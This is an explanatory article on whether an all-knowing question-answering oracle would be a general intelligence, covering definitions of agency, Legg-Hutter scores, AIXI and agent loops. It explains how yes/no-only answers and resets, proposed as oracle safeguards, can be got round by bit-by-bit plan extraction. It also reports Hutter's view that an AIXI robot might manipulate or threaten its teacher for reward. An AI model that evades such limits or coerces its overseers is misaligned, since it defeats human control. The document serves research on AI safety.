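# Whether an all-knowing question-answering system would become a general intelligence that speaks on its own initiative

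## What is an all-knowing system that only answers questions?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an oracle is a system that affects the world only by answering the questions people put to it. The ideal case is an oracle that knows everything. Asked about the cause of a disease or the proof of a theorem, it would give the correct answer, then output nothing more until the next question. Even if the dam above a town were about to fail, it would give the hour only if someone asked.

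Such a system would answer questions better than any person, but it would do nothing until asked. People disagree about whether it would already have general intelligence, the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks a person can. They also disagree about whether its knowledge would eventually lead it to speak or act unasked and, if not, what engineers would have to add.

### Oracles, tools and agents

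Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) give the usual definition in *Thinking inside the box*, describing an Oracle AI as a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They wanted a way to use a system much more intelligent than its makers without having to trust its goals, and they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The LessWrong forum's entry on the subject credits the name to Bostrom. Computer scientists also use "oracle" for a component that a larger program queries about one domain. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat the software that solves equations and computes integrals as a primitive oracle of this kind. The all-knowing oracle, by contrast, is a complete system that can be asked about any subject.

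An oracle still affects the world, as Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, because its answers change what people decide to do. Sarma and Hay mention proposals to limit this effect by allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers, and by resetting the system after each question so that it cannot influence a user over many conversations.

A tool AI produces information or plans for a person to use or discard, and does not carry them out. An oracle that gives advice is a tool in this sense, but a tool need not wait for a question. For example, a program that shows a bank clerk a list of suspicious payments every morning is a tool but not an oracle. An agent chooses actions over time to pursue a goal and adjusts them to what happens. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial adviser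 program that can only recommend trades with one that executes them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven published definitions of an agent, and an oracle meets some but not others. Under the definition in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent only has to perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors, which an oracle can do with a text box and a screen. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an agent to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda, which excludes an oracle that has none. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leans toward the broad view, treating a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose available actions consist of text. The narrower sense, which requires a goal, is more useful because the broad one also covers thermostats and doesn't help predict whether an oracle will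 speak unasked.

A user may be unable to tell an oracle from a system that also acts in the world. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that take a query and return a response like any other oracle, but between the two they break a goal into parts, generate further queries, revise the plan and decide when to stop. Some also edit files or call web services before they answer. Because those systems act in the world, they are no longer oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

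Initiative and autonomy are easy to run together. Initiative means starting to speak or act when nobody has asked for that output at that moment. Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries on without human direction or approval once it has started. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0, where the system can act only as the person in charge dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They put AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, at A.3, because it chooses and plays its moves without human oversight, though people start and end its games. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets A.2 and needs human input to begin a task. So AlphaGo has a fair amount of autonomy and no initiative, while a smoke alarm has initiative and hardly any autonomy. (Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" differently again, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) records: a system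 lacks it to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning.)

### Four kinds of question

Suppose the person at the keyboard manages the reservoir behind the dam. She can ask about:

- facts: how much water does the reservoir hold today?
- predictions: how full will it be at the end of August?
- "what if" cases: how full would it be at the end of August if the dam released a tenth less water from May onwards?
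- plans: which schedule of releases would most likely keep it above half full until the autumn rains?

Predictions and "what if" questions look alike, but a system can be good at one and bad at the other. A reservoir's records may show that low releases go with low water, because managers cut releases in dry years. A system that extends this pattern will correctly predict low water when it sees a cut, but it would be wrong to conclude that cutting releases empties the reservoir. Statisticians write P(X | a) for the probability of an outcome X given that one observes action a, and P(X | do(a)) for the probability of X if one intervenes to do a.

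Answering a planning question means searching over the answers to "what if" questions. Given a goal X and a set A of possible plans, the best plan is the a in A that maximizes P(X | do(a)). In principle, the manager could ask "what if" about every plan and choose the best one herself, but with ten possible release settings a week for twenty weeks, there are 10²⁰ plans. With a planning question, she leaves both the search and the choice to the machine.

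This is why planning questions matter most for whether an oracle could become an agent. A person or program can carry out a plan as written, report what happened and ask for the next step, whereas someone given a fact must still work out what to do about it. A plan also settles matters the asker never raised. The manager didn't mention the fish downstream, but the schedule that best protects her water level may kill them. An oracle that answers such questions well has all the knowledge an agent would need to bring about X, though it need not be pursuing X itself.

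### What "all-knowing" can mean at most

No system could answer every question. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They list limits that even such a system would face, and several of these apply directly to an oracle.

Logic sets the strictest limit on what such a system could answer. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will finish or run forever. Suppose a program H always got this right. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong about D either way, so no method can decide every program, though many individual programs are easy to decide. Similarly, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms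 that a machine could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about arithmetic without a proof.

Other questions have an answer that a computer could find in principle, but only with an infeasible amount of computation. Perfect chess requires an exhaustive search through a tree of possible games that is too large even for very advanced computers. Genewein and colleagues add that this may matter little in practice, since programs play superb chess with a tiny fraction of that computation. An oracle could therefore suggest a very good move, but often could not guarantee that it was the best possible one.

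Incomplete observation is a different obstacle. Instruments have finite precision and nobody measures everything, so the evidence may not determine the August water level, however well a system reasons from it. The best answer is then a probability, and a correct one is well calibrated, meaning that events the oracle gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Physical time is another limit. Some processes, such as the weather, living organisms and economies, are hard to simulate accurately, and experiments on them take as long as the processes themselves. If only a ten-year trial can show whether a drug is safe after ten years, the answer takes ten years. An oracle is at a greater disadvantage here than an agent would be, because it cannot start the trial and can only recommend one if someone asks.

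Genewein and colleagues caution that we can't tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is achievable. The limits rule out omniscience, but they still allow for a system that knows vastly more than humanity does.

An oracle also cannot correctly answer some questions whose true answer depends on the answer it gives. Suppose it must reply "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" A "yes" is false because the oracle did not answer "no", and a "no" is false because it did. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) proved that for any device that draws conclusions about the universe containing it, there is some yes-or-no question that the device cannot be sure of getting right, whatever its computing power and whatever the laws of physics. Adding a second oracle to cover the questions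 the first may get wrong does not remove the limit, because the two together form one device to which the same result applies.

Someone else may still know what a person will do, even if telling that person could make the prediction false. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson imagines Alice predicting what Bob will do. If she tells him, he can defy her, but she can seal the prediction in an envelope and show him afterwards that she was right. Other questions have more than one correct answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), Heitzig describes a start-up whose chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1 and 0.9 if it announces 0.9.

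An "all-knowing" system can, at most, answer every answerable question correctly, give a calibrated probability when the evidence is inconclusive, and report that the answer is unknown when no method can determine it.

### From text predictor to assistant

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the closest existing thing to a general oracle. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

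Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a large body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that followed. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and 2.3 if p was 0.1. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a model that predicts text. Given a question, it produces a plausible continuation, which may be an answer or, as on an exam paper, more questions.

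Developers fix that by training the model further on dialogues in which a user asks a question and an assistant replies well. The model learns to produce a reply, followed by a special token that marks the end of the turn.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model produces many outputs, which a human rater, another model or an automatic test scores. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining rewards matching existing text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that scores well, which on a long task can include planning ahead. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained this way have learned to make decisions implicitly.

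To use the finished model, a program sends it text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks a token, adds it to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the end marker appears, and then the computation stops. Between messages, an ordinary chatbot's model computes nothing for that conversation, so it isn't choosing to stay silent. The event that starts a run is its trigger. In a chat window the trigger is the user's message, but it can also be a clock or an incoming email.

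A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that calls it repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its outputs. The scaffold might send the model a goal and a list of permitted commands. The model returns text that names a command, such as a web search. The scaffold then runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes making such systems safer by keeping the goals and actions in scaffold code that people can audit, and giving the predictor neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can rank very differently as an agent depending on its scaffold and environment.

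### Could it, would it, and is it connected?

Whether an oracle would ever speak up is thus three questions, and a "yes" to one of them is no evidence for the others.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

A system's disposition is what it tends to do when it has the chance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such tendencies propensities. One of its test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which tests attitude to risk more than skill. The paper also measures ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how they performed on tasks.

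Connection refers to what starts the system running and what its outputs can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that is able to correspond with people by email but cannot do so without access to a mail service.

The oracle at the failing dam has the capability, since it would give the right hour to anyone who asked. It lacks the connection, because it runs only when it receives a question and nobody asked one. An engineer could supply the connection with a timer that feeds the dam's sensor readings to the system every minute and a line from its output to the control room. The system's disposition would matter only after that, because knowing exactly when the dam will fail does not determine what it does on each run. It might send a warning, summarise the readings and stop, or send the control room too many alarms about trivial leaks.

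## Would answering every question already be general intelligence?

If general intelligence is only a capability, an all-knowing question-answering system has it, since it can work out whatever a person could. If general intelligence also requires a disposition to set and pursue goals, the system may lack it no matter how much it knows. Published definitions differ on whether this disposition is required, so people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether to call it generally intelligent.

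### The case for yes

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that today's large language models already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, and computer and data science at the University of California San Diego. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. According to Johnson's account for the university, they don't think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman abilities.

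Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is roughly the level of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers. AI systems have also begun to produce major original research. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to a version of the equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. An all-knowing oracle would reach all three tiers, because someone can pose each test as a question.

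Chen and colleagues also discuss systems that stay silent until prompted, in a passage that appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They concede that language models do not form independent goals or start acting unprompted as humans do, and that even coding agents typically run only when a user sets them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately, but only when someone consults it.

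They make a similar argument about bodies. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, they say, and would regard an entity that answered any question accurately but never moved as profoundly intelligent. They also think a system needs only the ability to answer "what if" questions to understand the world, and an all-knowing oracle could answer all of them.

### Must a general intelligence form its own goals?

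Will Conner, a commenter on the Daily Nous article who disclaims any expertise, objects that answering every question may not be enough for general intelligence. A system may also have to apply what it learned in one field to another, set itself new goals when it meets something unfamiliar, and adjust its approach as it works towards them. If so, an oracle would fail the last two requirements, however good its answers.

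By Conner's account, Chen and colleagues support the Delphi comparison by saying that people easily conflate intelligence and autonomy because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. Conner answers that neither remark bears on whether autonomy is necessary for general intelligence. He is right, because two properties can be distinct and still always occur together. The Delphi comparison doesn't settle the question either, since the dispute is about whether such a system would be generally intelligent.

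The example of the alien on the radio has a related weakness. Conner points out that we may be willing to call the alien intelligent without having decided that it is *generally* intelligent. Another commenter, Daniel Story, adds that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss motor control as peculiar to humans when a critic raises it.

Chen and colleagues could have used their own definition to give a better reply. Forming a goal involves working out which goal suits the situation and then adopting it. An oracle can do the first part. Suppose a landslide narrows the reservoir and the manager does not know what to aim for. She can describe what the town cares about and ask what she should now try to achieve. Each morning she can report the water level and ask whether the aim or the plan should change. She can also ask which question she should be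 asking. She only has to ask and decide to follow the answers, while the oracle does all the difficult thinking.

But she also contributes vigilance. A good engineer on night duty notices that a gauge looks odd without being asked about it. Noticing is a cognitive task, and an oracle doesn't do it unless someone asks a question. The definition requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks, so an oracle could lack this one and still qualify, though vigilance is part of so many human jobs that the exception is larger than it first appears.

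Whether the improved reply succeeds therefore depends on whether generality means being able to think through any task or actually taking tasks on. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives a reason to define it by ability. A paralysed person is still intelligent, and so might be a machine whose programming made it believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. Both could have the capacity for intelligent behaviour without the disposition. His examples support only part of what the oracle's defenders need, because the paralysed person still has goals, and perhaps the machine does too, while the oracle may have none.

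### A table of all the answers

Block mainly argued against the idea that giving good answers is enough to be intelligent. He first strengthened the idea by no longer relying on human judges, who are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block instead considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. An all-knowing oracle has that capacity by definition.

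Block's counterexample is a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. After each user message, it looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block supposed that a "very large and clever team" had written all the replies in advance (quoted in Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, would pass any test made of questions, but it only retrieves text. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He did not require human-like processing, and said that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be just as intelligent as we are.

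Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made this argument against Chen and colleagues in the Daily Nous discussion. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could handle any task that uses a keyboard, but only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. In his view, we infer intelligence from behaviour because it is the best explanation. We can reasonably do this for an unaided human because we know roughly what kind of thing is producing the answers. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been filling the shop with imitations.

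One reply is that no one could build the table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, conversations of only 100 words. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that the table is finite if conversations have a maximum length, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with that length.

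Choi turns this into a measure of intelligence. He divides log N, where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, by C, the length in bits of a full description of the system. Blockhead's log N is about 1,300 and its C is about 10⁴⁰³, so its score is practically zero. A short program for long multiplication covers numbers of any size, so its N grows without limit while its C stays the same. Choi says that a system memorizes if C has to grow with the number of outputs, and knows if C stays fixed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the simpler example of a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12.

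Maudlin accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe but says this is irrelevant, because his claim is about what the word "intelligent" means. I think he is right about that much. Choi's measure even supports Block, since it depends on a system's internal description as well as its outputs.

However, the argument is weaker against an all-knowing oracle than against a chatbot. There are infinitely many arithmetic questions alone, so no finite table could answer them all, and Choi concludes that any finite system that does must contain a general method. Someone would also have to fill in the table. Block's team could write sensible small talk, but they would already need an oracle to supply correct answers to questions that no human can answer. So answering every answerable question correctly would not make a system intelligent by definition, but it would be excellent evidence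 that the system contains general methods.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion and argues that Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals that it lacks intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, would count the machine as intelligent if it performed well across a huge range of situations, whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

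Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects specifically to crediting language models with intelligence. Engineers build them to produce convincing language, so treating that language as evidence of thought is circular. He argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, which is weaker than knowing it. But he allows that the distinction matters little for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. It would also matter little for an oracle whose answers were always correct, on every subject where answers can be checked.

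### A score for pursuing goals

Legg and Hutter accept the lookup table because they define intelligence by results, but the results they have in mind are not answers. After comparing dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

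- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
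- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one. If the coins may be biased, it does better by keeping count and adjusting its guesses. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score because it does well in only one environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

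Knowledge raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence only if the agent uses it to get reward. They write that success in the real world requires one to be "more than an insightful spectator". They discuss a 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and knowledge possessed, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They also regard solving a hard problem immediately as a sign of experience, and reserve "intelligence" for learning and adapting quickly.

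They consider a system that is intelligent but has no objective, and they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That conclusion is too hasty for an oracle, because anyone can observe its intelligence by asking it a question, and its answers may be very useful to people who have objectives of their own.

Under the original formula, where rewards run from 0 to 1, a system without goals would usually have a low score but one above zero, because it would still receive some rewards by luck. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, also allow punishments, with rewards from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image that punishes whatever the original rewards. They choose the programming language used to measure K so that an environment and its mirror image have equally short programs, and therefore equal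 weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so if it can expect 0.5 in one, it can expect −0.5 in the other. Because each such pair cancels, the agent's total score over all environments is exactly 0.

An oracle whose answers depend only on the questions would do very well in an environment that rewards correct answers. In the mirror-image environment, which punishes correct answers, it would keep giving them and do equally badly. Its total score would be 0, the same as that of a machine that repeats one action forever. The score measures how well a system pursues reward, so it can be 0 even for an oracle that knows everything but pursues no goal.

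A simple program could use the oracle to score very highly. It would describe each situation to the oracle, including the rewards so far, ask which action would bring the most reward, and then carry out the answer. Nearly all of the combined system's ability would come from the oracle, and its goal would come from the program's question. So a score of 0 for the oracle alone doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge an agent needs.

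The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the weights' basis in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Alexander and Hutter note that the score also depends on the choice of programming language. A language that made chess environments the easiest to program, for instance, could turn the score into a measure of chess ability. Likewise, with the original rewards from 0 to 1, a language that favoured question-answering environments could give an oracle a high score.

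### Which parts of agency does an oracle have?

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, a working paper updated in July 2026) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Unlike a single number, this profile shows which abilities an oracle has and which it lacks. The right-hand column below applies the list to the all-knowing oracle.

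| Capacity | What it involves | Does the oracle have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours | Partly: it can represent all of these, but may detect only what people tell it |
| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals and directing resources towards them | Not necessarily: it can work towards an answer without any lasting goal |
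| Expectation | Assigning expected values to the available behaviours | On request, using the asker's options and values |
| Decision-making | Selecting and initiating behaviour | Partly: it can select an option but does not initiate it |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Formulating and carrying out sequences of actions | Partly: it can formulate a plan but does not carry it out |
| Learning | Noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations | Optional: it can revise a forecast if someone reports the result, but need not retain the change |
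| Autonomy | Exercising the other six more or less without outside control | No |

Chai and Railton credit even a robotic vacuum cleaner with some agency if it learns a map of the room, starts up periodically to check for dust and switches itself on or off accordingly. The vacuum cleaner can carry out a whole task without help, which the oracle can't do despite knowing vastly more. In this respect the oracle resembles AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which Chai and Railton say people do not typically consider an agent because it only makes predictions.

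They nevertheless call agency a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent. An agent acts on its expectations, finds out where they were wrong and corrects them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. Evolution may have worked similarly, with each gain in agency making further intelligence useful.

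This is a good reason to think that agency helps produce intelligence, but it doesn't show that a finished system must keep acting to remain intelligent. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year. An oracle might have come from a process full of trial and error and now do nothing except answer questions.

### Which definitions include the oracle?

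Definitions of general intelligence based on cognitive ability generally include a system that can answer every question. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They take this threshold from *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues, which rates performance and autonomy separately. A system can therefore rank at the top for performance while people keep control of everything it does, and the all-knowing oracle is an extreme example.

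*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead lists the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, including reasoning, memory and the processing of images and sound, and scores AI systems on each. An oracle would do extremely well on knowledge and reasoning. But it would fail the tests of vision and hearing if it accepted only text, and it could not store new memories if its operators reset it after every question. Engineers could fix both problems without giving it any initiative.

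Definitions based on pursuing goals generally exclude the oracle. It fails Conner's proposed conditions because it adopts no goals, and its Legg-Hutter score can be 0 for the same reason. On Block's view, whether it is intelligent depends on its internal processing, though a system that answered every answerable question would almost certainly contain the kind of general processing he found missing from the lookup table. Chai and Railton do not set a threshold for general intelligence, but by their account the oracle has only part of the agency that normally develops alongside such intelligence.

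*Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may depend on the sense of the term. An all-knowing oracle is a general intelligence if the term means being able to do the thinking that nearly any task requires, but not if it also means taking up tasks without being asked. The first definition is more helpful here because it leaves open whether a system with that much ability would ever act on it.

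## What turns a question-answerer into an agent?

A programmer can turn an oracle into an agent with a few lines of ordinary code. The code describes the situation to the oracle, queries it for the action that would best serve a goal, carries out that action, records the result and repeats the process. The oracle still only answers questions, but the combined system is an agent because it pursues a goal over time and adjusts to what happens.

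### The loop

At the reservoir, the program could look like this:

```
goal = "keep the reservoir above half full until the autumn rains"
history = []

every Monday at 08:00:
    history.add("observed: " + read_sensors())
    action = oracle("Goal: " + goal + ". History: " + history +
                    ". Which valve setting, chosen now, best serves the goal?")
    set_valves(action)
    history.add("we chose: " + action)
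```

The program supplies four things the oracle lacks: a goal, a trigger (the clock), a memory (the history) and a means of action (the motors that move the valves). Without the motors, the system is a tool that recommends a setting every Monday. Without the clock, it waits for someone to start it. Without the history, it may keep choosing a setting that has already failed three weeks in a row. Without the goal, the question has no definite answer, because the best setting for the farmers may be the worst for the fish.

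None of these parts has to be intelligent. A clock is about the simplest trigger, though a programmer could replace it with a rule for deciding when it is worth speaking or acting. She could also have the program ask the oracle which goal to adopt, but she would still have to choose the standard for judging goals and write the code that adopts the answer.

The manager could instead ask once for the whole summer's schedule, but a schedule fixed in May can't be adjusted after a storm in June. A complete plan would need a setting for every possible course of events. With ten possible water readings a week for twenty weeks, there are 10²⁰ of these. The loop needs only twenty answers, because each week's question covers only what has actually happened.

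### Yes-or-no answers are enough

Limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no", and resetting it after every question, would slow this program down but not stop it. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 bits to write down, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such plans, or about 10³⁰¹, so nobody could ask about them one by one. A program can instead build a best plan from left to right:

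```
plan = ""
repeat 1000 times:
    if oracle("Does some best plan begin with " + plan + "0?") == "yes":
        plan = plan + "0"
    else:
        plan = plan + "1"
```

Before each question, at least one best plan begins with the bits found so far. If the answer is "yes", adding a 0 keeps this true. If it is "no", every such plan continues with a 1, so the program adds a 1. After 1,000 questions, the program has a complete best plan. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction because it replaces a search with a series of yes-or-no decisions.

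The wording of the questions matters when more than one plan is best. Suppose each plan has three bits and the best plans are 011 and 101. If the program asks separately whether some best plan has a 1 in the first, second and third position, it gets three "yes" answers and puts together 111, which is not a best plan. If it asks instead whether some best plan begins with 0, then with 00, then with 010, it gets "yes", "no" and "no", which leaves 011.

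Suppose the reservoir manager wants a fixed schedule, with one of ten valve settings for each of the twenty weeks. She could number all 10²⁰ such schedules with 67 bits, so she would need 67 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit. Resetting the oracle between questions makes no difference, because each question repeats the bits found so far. A strict limit on questions would be more effective, since after ten answers she would still have about 10¹⁷ schedules to choose from.

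Each answer is only one bit, but the oracle needs its full planning ability to produce that bit, because it can't determine whether some best plan begins with a 0 without working out how good the best plans are.

### When the loop is inside the oracle

The loop can also run unseen between the question and the answer. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* gives a formal model of such systems. In this model, an ordinary oracle's response probabilities depend only on the query q. An agentic oracle also has a hidden state h, which can hold notes and unfinished plans, and it may have access to an environment in some state e, such as a folder of files. Together, q, h and e determine the probabilities of its response and of its next hidden state. With only one possible hidden state and no changing environment, it behaves exactly like an ordinary oracle.

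*Computing with Agentic Oracles* proves that an ordinary oracle with a controlling program can reproduce what an agentic oracle does. The proof assumes that the agentic oracle is itself an ordinary oracle plus a program, and that the builder has a full description of that program. The controlling program can then run the steps that the agentic oracle would have run internally. Agency therefore doesn't require a different kind of answerer. But the proof often won't apply to commercial products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which may use private tools and memory that outsiders can't reach.

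Where the memory sits affects how much processing a task requires. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of information. An agentic oracle that keeps its state reads 100,000 tokens. An ordinary oracle may have to reread the whole history at every step, for a total of 5,050,000 tokens. If reusing a stored token takes a tenth as much processing as reading a new one, the agentic oracle's total rises to the equivalent of 595,000 tokens, and its advantage falls from about fiftyfold to about eightfold.

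A wrong action can also put the goal permanently out of reach, whereas an ordinary oracle's mistake can usually be fixed with one more question. If each step has a 1% chance of putting the goal out of reach, the chance of avoiding this for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With any constant risk per step, however small, failure eventually becomes nearly certain, so an agent can run indefinitely with a good chance of success only if that risk keeps shrinking.

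### AIXI: a predictor and a rule for choosing

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is the same loop with an ideal predictor. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as a one-line formula. Split in two, it reads:

```
Decide:   a_k = arg max  Σ  …  max  Σ  [r_k + … + r_m] × W
Predict:  W   = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q for which
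                U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one in the agent's life.
- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward in each cycle. Each "max" runs over the possible actions in one cycle, and the Σ after it runs over the observations and rewards that might follow.
- q is a computer program that might describe the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
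- U is a universal computer, which runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards.
- W is the total weight of all the programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards.

The second line predicts what will happen by considering every program that fits the agent's experience so far and giving shorter programs more weight. The first line adds up the future rewards, averages them over what might happen and picks the action with the highest average. The "max" and Σ steps alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next.

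For example, suppose that only two programs still fit the evidence, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the first program is right, action B earns 3 if the second is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI chooses A. If a later observation rules out the first program, AIXI switches to B.

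Replacing "max" with "min" leaves the predictions unchanged, but the agent chooses B because it now seeks the lowest reward. The goal therefore comes entirely from the reward and the rule for choosing, not from the predictor.

These parts can have large effects. Hutter thinks a robot with AIXI as its brain, living in human society, would probably improve itself because this would help it collect reward. He lists manipulating or threatening its teacher as another way for it to get more. He adds that much depends on its upbringing and that few questions about its behavior have been worked out. The predictor alone has no reason to do any of this, because it gains nothing from higher rewards.

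No computer can run AIXI exactly. A program could get closer and closer to AIXI's choice, but in general there would be no way to tell when it had reached it. Computable approximations work on small problems. One learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### How much of the work can prediction do?

AIXI chooses each action by searching through every possible sequence of future actions, which is an enormous search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of that search with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This choice is at least as good as its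 predicted behaviour, and once the choice is in its history, Self-AIXI predicts better behaviour from itself in future.

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the performance of Self-AIXI, a self-predicting agent, approaches AIXI's. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five small environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

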